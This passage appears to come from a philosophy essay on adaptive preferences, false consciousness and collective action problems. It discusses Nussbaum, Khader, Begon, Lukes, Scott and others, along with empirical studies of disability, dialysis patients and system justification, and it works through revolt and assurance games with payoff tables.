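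Nussbaum does not think unconscious adjustment is a fault in itself. Most adults have dropped their childhood ambitions, often without noticing why, and this casts no doubt on their commitment to the work they do now. She therefore looks at what people have come to want. On her view, as Begon describes it, a preference is adaptive if someone formed it in response to diminished options and it is for something they ought not to prefer. This makes a woman's unconsidered wish to earn her own living reliable, but not a carefully considered preference for a life with physical abuse. Rosa Terlazzo objects that this shows too little respect for people whose idea of a good life differs from Nussbaum's list.

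Khader's definition lies between Elster's and Nussbaum's. For her, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is incompatible with the person's basic well-being.
2. She formed it under unjust conditions, or conditions that were bad for her basic well-being.
3. It would disappear if she had better conditions or better information.

An oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango fails the first condition. A rich man's taste for dangerous sports may meet the first but fails the second. The third condition excludes a preference that a woman would keep whatever her circumstances, such as a religious commitment to a life of severe fasting.

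Khader counts behaviour as well as attitudes, so her definition covers people whose values are sound. Some of them are mistaken about the facts, and others trade one part of their well-being for another because they cannot have both. She thinks few people have absorbed their oppression so completely that it distorts almost their whole view of the world. Vasanti's decision to stay seems to meet all three conditions, even if Baber is right that she never wanted to be beaten. An observer who calls her preference adaptive in Khader's sense has therefore not shown that her reasoning was faulty, and is also predicting what she would do in a better situation.

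### Three ways for a preference to mislead

Calling a preference adaptive can mean that the person formed it irrationally, that it is a bad guide to what is good for her, or that it is a bad guide to what society owes her. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, argues that critics of the concept often confuse these meanings, and so mistake a claim about what society owes a woman for an insult to her intelligence.

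Begon uses a test from Ben Colburn to decide whether a preference is irrational. A preference is irrational if it depends on an influence that could no longer explain it once the person knew about that influence. The fox could not tell himself "these grapes are sour because I can't reach them". Begon also gives the example of a woman who gave up on becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. The woman rejects his view that women are not cut out for science, so if she realised how he had influenced her, she would have to find another reason for her choice or reconsider it.

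Other people adapt their preferences for reasons they can state openly. A disabled student may stay away from university because the ones she could attend are badly equipped and treat disabled students poorly. Her choice is sensible and may well be best for her in these circumstances, but a government would still be wrong to conclude from it that she has had a fair chance of an education. The results for Begon's cases are as follows.

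| Case | Irrational? | Bad guide to her interests? | Bad guide to what justice owes her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox gives up on the grapes | Yes | Yes | No, since justice does not require grapes |
| A student avoids an inaccessible university but would like an accessible one | No | No, as things stand | Yes |
| Someone turned away by prejudiced employers deliberately learns to care more about hobbies than work | No | No, as things stand | Yes |
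| A woman gives up science because of a teacher whose views she rejects | Yes | Yes | Yes, if justice requires a fair chance at such a career |
| A woman gives up science and agrees with the teacher that it is not for women | No | No, given her present values | Yes |

The woman in the last row is the hardest to judge. Begon accepts that her preferences may be a good guide to her interests because they fit with everything else she believes and wants. A defender of objective lists would disagree, and so would a hedonist who thought she would have enjoyed the laboratory.

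Begon also moves rather quickly from the irrationality of a preference to a conclusion about the person's interests. If the grapes really are sour, the fox is right to leave them alone, even though he formed his preference foolishly. Elster makes the same point about beliefs. He describes a man whose belief that he will be promoted comes only from wishing for it, but who also happens to have excellent evidence for it. A faulty process is a reason to look for other evidence about what is good for someone, but it does not show that her preference is mistaken.

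These distinctions matter because they affect what kind of help people need. The student needs a university that she can get into and around, but her view of education doesn't have to change. Someone who has concluded that university is "not for people like me" may not apply even after ramps and lifts are installed. Begon thinks that helping her would also take discussion, so that she can come to see herself as someone who might go.

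### Whether adaptation is the problem at all

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no stand on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Suppose a woman who cannot afford to travel takes up gardening and comes to love it, though she would never have tried it if she had been able to go abroad. Her preference is adaptive, and nobody would worry about it. Now suppose another woman, with money, a supportive family and every opportunity to leave, prefers to stay with a man who beats her. Limited options had nothing to do with her preference, but it is at least as worrying as Vasanti's. Adaptation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a preference bad. Whatever is wrong must be something else, such as the beatings, the injustice or a lack of information.

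In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Eftekhari argues in reply to Dorsey that only some adaptive preferences are problematic. A more modest defence of the concept is that adaptation, even if it is not a fault, affects what an observer can learn from a preference. A woman whom no employer would hire might say that she does not want a job whether or not she would enjoy one. Dorsey can accept this defence, because it treats adaptation as a reason to doubt what someone would want if she had more options, and leaves open whether what she has is bad for her.

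Terlazzo, in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), argues that the answer can depend on when one asks, because the same preference can be good for the person who now has it and a misfortune for the person she was before. This can happen when an experience deeply changes what someone cares about. Suppose the woman who gave up science became a philosopher, and after twenty years she loves philosophy and has no wish to work in a laboratory. Philosophy may now be better for her than science would be. It can also be true that the girl in the science class would have been better off with a different teacher and the scientific career she would then have come to love.

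This seems right, and it separates two accusations that observers tend to make together. The first is that a woman's upbringing wronged her and deprived her of a better life. The second is that she is acting against her interests by carrying on as she is. The first can be true even when the second is false, and an outsider who makes her give up the life she has adapted to may harm her again.

### Whether her consent counts

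How someone came to have a preference may also affect what other people are allowed to do to them. Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). A visitor admires an ornament in your house, and you offer it to him. Normally he does nothing wrong by taking it. But suppose you always put other people's wishes first because your family punished you whenever you wanted something for yourself. You sincerely want him to have the ornament, and you approve of your generosity when you think about it. Pettigrew thinks it would still be somewhat wrong for him to take it, though much less so than if he had threatened you.

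In Pettigrew's second case, you have an illness that will leave you too weak to work. An experimental operation might cure you or kill you. You agree to it because your school, your parents and everything you have read or watched have taught you that only productive lives are worth anything. Pettigrew thinks that your consent is again less than fully effective, and that a surgeon who operates does not act well.

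Generosity and caring a great deal about one's own work are not objectionable in themselves, so Pettigrew concludes that the trouble lies in how people came to have these preferences. Other people's influence alone cannot be the problem, since it shapes nearly every preference. He uses a third case to argue that the injustice of the influence cannot be the problem either. Holt has never wanted children but agrees to have one under pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises the childless. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem to be a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have wanted one without the unjust pressure.

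Pettigrew attributes the difference to how much each process leaves to the person. The threat of punishment gave you little room to decide how much to care about your own wishes. In the surgery case you had that room, but your society had kept from you the other ways of thinking you would have needed. Holt had to spend time with a child but could make up their own mind about what it was like. Pettigrew compares this with Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law undignified, reflects on her more carefully, and comes to see her as spontaneous.

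The explanation is attractive, but the processes are hard to tell apart in practice. Holt cannot undo the decision to have a child, so Holt has a strong motive to find the games delightful, just as the fox who cannot reach the grapes has a motive to find them sour. Pettigrew mentions that people come to prefer what they have chosen or what they can get, but he does not say whether consent based on such preferences counts. Holt's wish for a second child is better evidence of what Holt wants than contentment with the first, because the people who penalise the childless already have what they wanted and Holt is freer to refuse.

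It is also unclear what the surgeon should do. If she refuses to operate, the patient still has the illness and still believes it will make his life worthless. She could try to supply what he has lacked by introducing him to people who live with the illness and think their lives are good, but he would still have to decide whether to believe them.

### Disability

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54 per cent rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outsiders imagine such lives to be undesirable. Almost half of this group did not rate their lives so highly, however, so the figure hardly shows that disability makes no difference.

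An outsider who doubts these favourable answers can put them down to adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes objects that misapplying the idea of adaptive preferences in this way can "simply entrench pre-existing biases". The outsider starts by assuming that a disabled life must be worse. When a disabled woman tells him that hers is good, he says she has adapted, and his only evidence is his original assumption. Barnes thinks Nussbaum's approach invites this reasoning because its list of central goods includes bodily health. Begon replies that the items on such a list can be more general, such as getting about, which a woman in a wheelchair can do without being able to walk.

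Barnes proposes distrusting a preference when it clashes with the rest of the person's life, especially with what makes her anxious or afraid. An example would be a battered woman who says she is happy at home but dreads the sound of the key in the door. Begon finds this too narrow, because women who have absorbed milder forms of sexism may feel no such conflict, and too broad, because people often feel anxious about things they are right to want, such as a demanding job.

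Elster's test gives outside observers better evidence than their own assumptions. Begon notes that many disabled people refuse cures when doctors offer them, so their preference persists even when the option becomes available again. Refusal is imperfect evidence of this preference, since treatment can be painful or risky and may mean losing one's place in a community. Elster also gives more weight to people who have tried both alternatives. People who became disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability, unlike most of those who pity them.

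*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared what patients felt with what healthy people expected. The patients' kidneys had failed, and a machine cleaned their blood. The researchers matched 49 patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Everyone first estimated their own mood in a typical week. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, the patients averaged 0.78 and the healthy people 0.67, on a five-point scale with positive numbers for pleasant moods.

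People may misremember their moods or claim to be happier than they are, so the researchers also gave everyone a handheld computer to record how they felt at various moments during a week. This time the patients' average was lower than the healthy people's. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Riis and colleagues concluded that the patients had largely, if not completely, adapted. The healthy people failed to foresee this when they were asked to predict what life on dialysis would be like.

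The patients made a similar mistake. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that they thought their mood would have been much better if they had never been ill, although the healthy people in the study were not clearly happier than they were. The patients misjudged this difference even though they had experienced both health and illness. Their hour-by-hour reports of their mood are more trustworthy than anyone's guesses about how they would feel in the other situation.

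The study measured only mood, and with 49 pairs it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A hedonist would infer that the patients were doing about as well as other people, while someone who values health or free time for their own sake would still think they had lost a good deal. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation as leaving people with more subjective well-being than their circumstances warrant. Applying this description to the patients requires knowing how cheerful a person on dialysis ought to be. The healthy people in the study misjudged even how cheerful such a person would be.

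### Widows and widowers in Bengal

Sen's best-known evidence of adaptation concerns health, which people are in a much worse position to report than their moods. In 1944, a year after the great famine in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the area around Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. According to Sen, nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, and no widow described her health as indifferent.

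Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen thought it very unlikely that they were so much healthier than the widowers. He inferred that the widows had come to accept their condition and no longer thought it worth complaining about. He drew attention to the word "indifferent" because illness has fairly clear medical standards, whereas whether people call their health indifferent depends on what they think it should be like.

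The gap is very large, but these answers alone cannot show what caused it. Girls in Bengal often married much older men, so the widows may have been younger than the widowers and in some ways healthier. A widow who depended on her husband's relatives may also have known she was unwell but thought it unwise to tell an official, particularly if one of the relatives was listening. Sen's explanation is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing each woman's answer with a medical examination and with what she would have said in private.

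Even if Sen is right, the survey is better evidence about the widows' beliefs than about their preferences. A woman who thinks constant tiredness is normal at her age has, in Elster's terms, misjudged her situation, but she may value good health as highly as anyone else. If someone told her that the tiredness was anaemia and that a doctor could treat it, she might want the treatment at once.

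## False consciousness and real interests

The Bengali widows may have come to think that constant tiredness was normal without anyone trying to persuade them. Elster denied that the powerful usually cause people to adapt. Theorists of *false consciousness* make the stronger claim that subordinate groups pick up mistaken beliefs from their society, and that these beliefs lead them to accept arrangements that harm them and benefit others.

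### From Engels to Lukács

The phrase comes from *Engels to Franz Mehring*, an 1893 letter in which Friedrich Engels says that a thinker produces ideology consciously "but with a false consciousness", because he does not know his real motives. Engels had theologians, philosophers and economists in mind, not oppressed people who misjudge their own interests. These thinkers suppose that ideas grow out of earlier ideas, and overlook the economic changes behind them. Such an economist thinks that free trade defeated mercantilism simply because it was the better theory. If so, Engels joked, Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus could have introduced free trade instead of going on crusade, and saved everyone five hundred years of misery.

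The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács gave "false consciousness" something like its present meaning in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He contrasted what workers actually think with their *imputed* consciousness, which is what they would think if they fully understood their situation and the interests arising from it. A survey of workers' opinions can reveal only what they actually think. Marxists still argue about his legacy. Roberts, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, declares the tradition that runs from Lukács to the Frankfurt School of critical theory dead, while Suther (2024), in *Marxism as Idealism*, replies that Roberts has misunderstood both of these concepts.

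In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter says that people can be wrong about what is good for them in itself or about how to get it. Writers on paternalism similarly distinguish mistakes about values from mistakes about facts. An observer who thinks workers are wrong about what is good in itself has to rely on a theory of what makes a life go well, and such theories are disputed.

### Three dimensions of power

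The best-known modern defence of these ideas is *Power* (Lukes, 2005), the second edition of a short book from 1974. Under its central definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's interests. People who disagree about what interests are will therefore also disagree about who has power. Lukes distinguishes three views of power, which he calls dimensions.

On the one-dimensional view, the powerful are those who win open disagreements. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and political nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded whose proposals succeeded. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that power can also keep a question from coming up for decision. Their two-dimensional view also covers grievances that people cannot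 get onto the agenda.

Lukes adds a third dimension of power, in which A shapes what B believes and wants so that B has no grievance. B may be unable to imagine an alternative, or may think that the existing order is natural or that God ordained it. Lukes calls this "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power". A wife who argues with her husband about money and loses, for example, is subject to the first kind. If she says nothing because she knows he will refuse to discuss it, she is subject to the second. If she has learned to think of money as men's business and it never occurs to her to ask, she is subject to the third.

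The third dimension requires that people's interests can differ from their present preferences. If B's interests were whatever B wanted, A could shape B's wants and then satisfy them without ever acting against B's interests, and so would have no power over B. Lukes therefore appeals to *real interests*, which he identifies by asking what B would choose "under conditions of relative autonomy", in particular independently of A's power. He insists that B, not A, must make this choice, for instance by taking part in democratic decisions.

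*Social Theory and the Problem of Power Part 5* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) notes that critics object to defining interests by hypothetical desires, the same difficulty as with the fully informed adviser. The test has other gaps. A wife who escaped her husband's influence might fall under her priest's, and her new choices might be no more her own. She might also freely choose to sacrifice her interests, as the father with the insurance policy did. William Connolly's version, which Lukes cites, partly deals with this. It counts one policy as more in a person's interest than another if she would choose its result *for herself* after experiencing the results of both.

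### How to observe a choice nobody has made

Lukes thinks observers can find evidence of what people would choose, and his main example is air pollution. Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary, which depended on US Steel, waited until 1962. US Steel seldom opposed controls openly. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, though Lukes notes that most of the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.40.

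East Chicago gives some idea of what people in Gary would have done if one company had not dominated the town, and hardly anyone will dispute that it is better not to breathe poison. Lukes assumes that cleaner air would not have led to job losses, which a steelworker in Gary might reasonably have doubted. The comparison with East Chicago is much weaker evidence that the company shaped what people wanted. Residents may have hated the smoke all along but thought it pointless to complain. Lukes himself places Crenson's study on the border between the second and third dimensions.

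Another method is to watch what people do when others' power over them weakens. Lukes takes this from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought that subordinate groups often profess one view of the world but occasionally show by their actions that they hold another. Lukes's examples include the Czechs' reaction when controls on them relaxed in 1968, and the Indian caste system, which outsiders often thought rested on general agreement. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes had frequently risen in rank within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rites, although the rules forbade it. People who climb a hierarchy may still approve of it, so Lukes gives more weight to the conversion of many Untouchables to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality.

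Such evidence can support a claim about real interests while undermining the claim of false consciousness. People who abandon a system as soon as they safely can evidently think they are better off without it, but they probably thought so before, in which case they were never deceived. If they change their minds slowly, after years of meetings and pamphlets, they may have been mistaken at first, but a sceptic can say that the campaigners merely replaced one influence with another.

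### What entitles the observer to say so

Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, discusses an older objection to the whole approach, that a theorist has no clear right to assume he knows better than the people he studies what they ought to think. Lukács answered that the working class, whose victory would abolish classes altogether, could see society as a whole, and that Marxists shared its point of view. Rosen does not think objectivity requires such a privileged position, though he accepts that a theorist without one has no guarantee of being right. But people often judge that they were wrong to think or feel as they once did, and Rosen sees no reason in principle why they cannot make the same judgement about others, provided they can justify it.

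However, someone who looks back on her own marriage remembers what it was like to be in it. An observer usually has no such memory, so although he may still be right, he needs better evidence than she does.

Lukes saw that claims about real interests could also help people who want to control others. If A overrides B's wishes for the sake of her real interests, A can say that his power over her will end once she recognises them. Lukes admitted that this seems to provide "a paternalist licence for tyranny". The alternative was to say that B has a real interest in running her own life, and that any control she resists violates it. He found this attractive, but it would count nearly all influence as power, so he relied on evidence of what B herself would choose.

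In 1981 Ted Benton argued that anyone who hopes to see the oppressed free themselves faces a paradox. Respecting the views they hold now leaves them as they are, but acting on their supposed real interests means that someone else is freeing them. Colin Hay complained that the idea of real interests implies "a vantage-point for the enlightened academic" (quoted in *A Critical Review on Power*, a student's online review by melonsea). The reviewer thinks Lukes's real problem is that he refuses to give outside observers the authority his theory needs. Both complaints have some merit. While B is under A's power, she cannot give the verdict that is supposed to count, so an outsider can only predict it. That prediction does not entitle him to interfere, though he can write a pamphlet and let people decide whether to read it.

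In the second edition, Lukes concedes that he had defined power badly. Power is a capacity that someone may never use, and people can also use it to advance the interests of others, so his definition covered only domination. He had also written as if each person had a single set of interests, when people have many that conflict. He adds that power over people's minds is at most partly effective, and quotes Susan Bordo, who argues that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know what they stand to gain, as Khader's Lydia does. Lukes still maintains that the ideas of real interests and false consciousness are not inherently paternalist.

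Dowding (2006), in *Three-Dimensional Power*, defends outside observers by denying that people have privileged access to their own reasons. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining and predicting someone's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Suppose Marta turns down three jobs, giving a different reason each time, and her brother notices that all three paid more than her husband earns. If he correctly predicts that she will refuse a fourth such job and accept one that pays less, he may understand her reasons better than she does. His prediction would not show that her choices are bad for her, because she may have good reason to value peace at home above a higher salary.

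### Mistaking silence for consent

An observer can also go wrong by believing what subordinate people say in front of the powerful. The political scientist James Scott opens *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply when the great lord passes, and silently farts. Scott calls the bow part of the *public transcript*. He uses *hidden transcript* for what subordinate people say and do out of their masters' sight, including gossip, jokes, songs, petty theft and slow work. The Pirzada women who told Narayan that they looked like water buffaloes were sharing part of their hidden transcript with her.

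Scott distinguishes two versions of false consciousness. In the "thick" version, subordinate people believe in the values that justify their position. In the "thin" version, they think only that the social order is inevitable. He rejects the thick version and accepts the thin one only under special conditions. One is that many subordinates can expect to hold power one day, as with Kandiyoti's young brides, who may eventually rule over their own daughters-in-law.

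Lukes replies that Scott sees resistance everywhere. A hidden transcript shows that some of the people who bow are unconvinced, but others may be sincere. Scott's approach also carries a risk similar to the one critics see in Lukács's, because an observer who finds no hidden criticism can always suppose that people have hidden it too well. Nothing would then count as evidence of consent.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. It goes beyond keeping quiet, since a person may join in denouncing dissidents she privately admires. Suppose ten people all want a new government, but most will say so only if enough others already have. One will speak out alone, two will join once 20 per cent have spoken, and the others need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. Only the first speaks, so an outsider counts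 nine supporters of the regime. Now suppose one of the two who needed 20 per cent becomes a little bolder and needs only 10. She joins the first, which brings in the other person who needed 20 per cent, and so on until nine of the ten are in open opposition, though none of them has changed their mind about the government. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

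Pretence can also turn into sincere belief. If parents hide their objections to an institution, their children may never hear any and may come to support it in earnest.

Researchers can look for hidden opinions with a *list experiment*. Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used one in early 2015 to find out whether Russians were lying to pollsters about supporting Vladimir Putin. They showed one randomly chosen group a list of politicians and another group the same list with Putin added, and asked people how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who supported Putin, without revealing whether any particular person did. The result was about 80 per cent, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions, so most of his reported support appeared to be sincere.

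In later experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022, the gap was 10 to 20 points. But the researchers also ran placebo lists, which suggested that the method itself produces estimates that are too low, and they concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated. A list experiment can help show whether people mean what they say, but not whether they would say the same with a free press, as Lukes's test would require.

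### Why people would believe what harms them

Rosen accepts that people can be mistaken about their interests, but he objects mainly to how Marxists explain these mistakes. Marxists hold that an oppressive society produces the beliefs it needs to survive. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks are good for giraffes, since natural selection explains how this came about. Rosen knows of no comparable mechanism for societies. *Lukes on power*, a blog essay, similarly criticizes Lukes for saying little about how some groups come to have such influence over others. People might also obey without believing anything false, like hostages who could overpower a lone gunman together but cannot coordinate.

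Marx explained false consciousness by arguing that the class that owns the factories also controls the schools, churches and newspapers. Kogelmann (2024) argues in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* that this explanation is incomplete because owners compete with one another. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 newspaper readers want to hear the ruling class's view and 400 want to hear a critical one. If ten newspapers all print the ruling class's view, they average at most 100 readers each. A newspaper that switches to the critical view can get 400, and some owner will care more about profit than about class. The newspapers will all print the ruling class's view only if few readers want a critical one.

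Kogelmann also cites evidence that propaganda mainly strengthens the views people already hold. Nazi radio increased anti-Semitism in parts of Germany that had a history of it. Elsewhere, a one-standard-deviation increase in radio access was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations of Jews and 45 per cent fewer letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*. In northeast Ukraine in 2014, Russian television increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates in areas that already favoured them, but reduced it where they had previously received less than about 30 per cent.

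This is good evidence about broadcasts to adults but weaker evidence about schools and churches, which reach people before they have settled views. People in the German towns with a history of anti-Semitism, for example, must have learned it from someone. The argument from competition also works only where critical newspapers can stay open, and many oppressive governments close them.

Kogelmann himself suggests that people accept the ruling ideology because believing it is good for them. The belief can protect their self-respect. A woman who has given up her career for her children may find it less painful to think that a woman's place is in the home than to think that others sacrificed her interests to their own. The belief can also motivate people. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offer an explanation of this kind for why only 29 per cent of Americans believe that the poor are trapped in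 poverty, compared with 60 per cent of Europeans, although upward mobility is about equally common on both continents. Where the state gives the poor little help, people need to work hard, and believing that hard work pays helps them do it.

People cannot believe something just because it would be useful, but they can be selective about evidence. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, avoid the test and plan their lives as if they were not at risk. Kogelmann accepts that this selectivity has limits. A slave could hardly convince himself that the law treated everyone equally, but a woman might persuade herself that her society's gender roles are "natural", because it is unclear what would count as evidence against such a vague claim.

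Rosen is wary of explaining irrational beliefs by their benefits, because people usually do better in the long run if their beliefs are true. A gambler may enjoy believing that his number will come up, but he will lose money if he bets on it. But if a worker wrongly thinks that the economy is fair, her mistake may do her very little harm, because her opinion alone will not change the economy.

If Kogelmann is right, a critic who corrects someone's false beliefs may make her worse off. He ranks a fair society first, believing the ideology in an unfair society second, and seeing through it in an unfair society last. Suppose these are worth 10, 4 and 1 to her. If *q* is the chance that changing her mind brings the system down, she can expect to gain only if

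10*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) > 4

which means that *q* must be more than one in three. One convert will almost never make that much difference, though a critic who goes on to persuade many others may eventually make up for the harm to the first.

The ranking is open to question. Kogelmann mentions that some people would rather know the truth even if it hurt, and that others think true beliefs are good in themselves. An ideology can also lead a believer to miss opportunities she could have taken without any revolution. For example, a woman who thinks her place is in the home may not apply for a job that she would have got and enjoyed.

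### Whether the disadvantaged defend the system more

*System justification theory*, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair and necessary. In its strongest form, it predicts that disadvantaged people will sometimes defend the system more than privileged people do. Taking part in a system that harms them makes people uncomfortable, and deciding that the system is fair relieves the discomfort.

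Jost and three colleagues reported support for this prediction in 2003, using five surveys in the United States. People on low incomes were more likely than those on high incomes to say that large pay differences are necessary to encourage effort. Low-income Latinos were more likely than high-income Latinos to trust government officials and to think that the government is run for everyone's benefit. Low-income respondents and African Americans were more willing than others to limit people's right to criticise the government.

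Larger studies have mostly failed to find the pattern. *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) analysed answers from 151,794 people in two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. On average, low-status groups usually saw the system as less legitimate than high-status groups did, or about equally legitimate. Brandt also found little sign that the predicted effect depended on a country's inequality or civil liberties. Brandt and many colleagues collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries for *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*. Again, people who placed themselves higher in society tended to see the system as more legitimate, though the relationship varied between people and countries.

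The effect may still appear in narrower circumstances. In a survey of 6,162 New Zealanders, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did. But they did not think better of the political system as a whole, and Māori supported it least.

These results count against the claim that the worst off defend the system most strongly. The worst off may still support it a good deal, though less than the rich do. It is also unclear what people mean when they express support. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (Zimmerman and Reyna, 2013) found that Americans endorsed the system's ideals more to promote an ideal society than to defend the actual one. Low-status respondents were more likely than high-status ones to notice that the system fell short of its ideals. A poor woman who tells an interviewer that hard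 work should bring success may therefore be criticising her country, but a researcher could easily count her answer as approval.

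## When each person chooses sensibly and everyone loses

People can keep up an arrangement that harms all of them even when each is well informed and doing the best she can for herself. Workers who see exactly how a system harms them may still do nothing about it. The psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich thought we need to explain why most hungry people do not steal and most exploited workers do not strike. Rosen considers it highly dubious to infer, as he says Marxists tend to, that people who accept an oppressive society must be suffering from false consciousness.

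### A revolt that nobody joins

Suppose that 1,000 tenants farm the land of one brutal landowner. Getting rid of him would give each of them 100 units of wellbeing. Each tenant who joins a revolt loses 10 units through danger and lost wages, and raises the revolt's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, so a revolt by all 1,000 is certain to succeed. These figures are invented, but they give the tenants the same order of preference that Barrett, in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, uses to set out Rosen's argument. The results for one tenant, Ines, are as follows.

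| | All the others revolt | None of the others revolts |
|---|---|---|
| Ines revolts | 90 | −9.9 |
| Ines stays at home | 99.9 | 0 |

If the others revolt, the landowner will almost certainly fall with or without her, so she is better off by 10 if she stays at home. If they do not, she loses 10 by joining, which gives her only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, worth 0.1. She therefore does better at home whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone else, so they all stay at home and end up with 0, when each could have had 90 if they had all revolted.

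This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the story behind the name, the police question two partners in crime separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

Ines would learn nothing new from a pamphlet explaining that the tenants would be better off without the landowner. She already knows that 90 is more than 0, but she cannot get the 90 by joining. Even if her neighbours convinced her that they were all going to revolt, she would still prefer to stay at home.

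Now suppose Ines would be ashamed to stay at home while her neighbours took the risk, and that the shame would lower her payoff by 20. She would feel no shame if nobody revolted.

| | All the others revolt | None of the others revolts |
|---|---|---|
| Ines revolts | 90 | −9.9 |
| Ines stays at home | 79.9 | 0 |

She now wants to revolt if the others do and to stay at home if they don't. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. It has two *Nash equilibria*, meaning outcomes in which nobody can do better by changing only her own choice. In one everyone revolts, and in the other nobody does. All the tenants prefer the first, but they can easily get stuck in the second. If *p* is the chance that all the others revolt, and otherwise none of them will, Ines does better by revolting when

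90*p* − 9.9(1 − *p*) > 79.9*p*

which means that *p* must be above 0.495. She has to think it about as likely as not that her neighbours will turn out. Knowing the truth about the landowner does not tell her this, and her neighbours are waiting to find out about her. A meeting at which they all promised to come might be enough, which gives the landowner a good reason to forbid meetings.

When nobody else revolts, Ines does not act against her own interests by staying at home in either game, because no other choice would have left her better off. The same was true of Cudd's couples, who could not change the wage gap by themselves. Someone who says that the thousand tenants are acting against their interests may be right about them as a group, even if no tenant is doing so individually.

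### How much this explains

Heath (2000), in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*, claims that "the vast majority of oppressive practices" do not depend on false or irrational beliefs. He sees a practical advantage in explaining these practices through collective action problems instead. Critics who call people irrational insult the people they want to help, who may then reject the criticism to show that they can think for themselves.

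Buchanan (2024), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, is not persuaded by this objection. Psychologists find irrationality in everyone, and nobody rejects their research as disrespectful. A theorist can also say that an ideology deludes men as well as women, or employers as well as workers. Heath's point gives an observer a reason to look at people's options before looking for faults in their thinking, but being more respectful does not make an explanation more likely to be true.

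Finlayson (2014) makes a more basic complaint in *On Mountains and Molehills*, which is that showing why perfectly rational people might fail to revolt does not show why actual people fail to. She also argues that the prisoner's dilemma is less of a trap than it looks. If the tenants are all alike and know each other to be rational, Ines should realise that the others will make the same decision she does, so her choice is between 90 and 0. This seems wrong, because her decision does not cause theirs. If they are going to revolt, she still gains 9.9 by staying at home.

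Finlayson is more convincing when she says that free riding is often not the main obstacle. Wanting other people to take all the risks is very different from "merely stopping short of martyrdom", and the first few people to act are likely to suffer badly. She adapts Rosen's example of the lone gunman so that the hostages have to form a human pyramid to reach a button on the ceiling that will electrocute him. It is no use telling a hostage to take her place in the pyramid, because she has no place until the hostages have agreed who stands where, and they lack the organisation to do that while the gunman is watching. Finlayson concludes that the failure of oppressed people to revolt is much less mysterious than Reich and Rosen suppose, though she thinks false consciousness may explain some cases where they could act but do not.

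Kirun Sankaran, whose argument Barrett describes, goes further than Heath. He holds that even where people have been deceived, showing them the truth will not change a bad convention. He defines a convention as a Nash equilibrium, so nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Even if every member of a community came to see its rules about women's chastity as unjust, each family would still face the penalties for being the first to break them.

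Footbinding in China shows how such a convention can end. Parents who left a daughter's feet unbound risked making her unmarriageable. The political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, where the practice fell only from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 but had disappeared by 1919. We would expect such a sudden fall if families had been waiting for each other. Reformers organised pledges so that families could give up the practice together. But Barrett points out that practices like this also rested on false beliefs about their effects and on the idea that they were natural and unalterable. Until someone corrected those beliefs, many parents preferred to carry on, so they had no collective action problem to solve.

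### Changing the game

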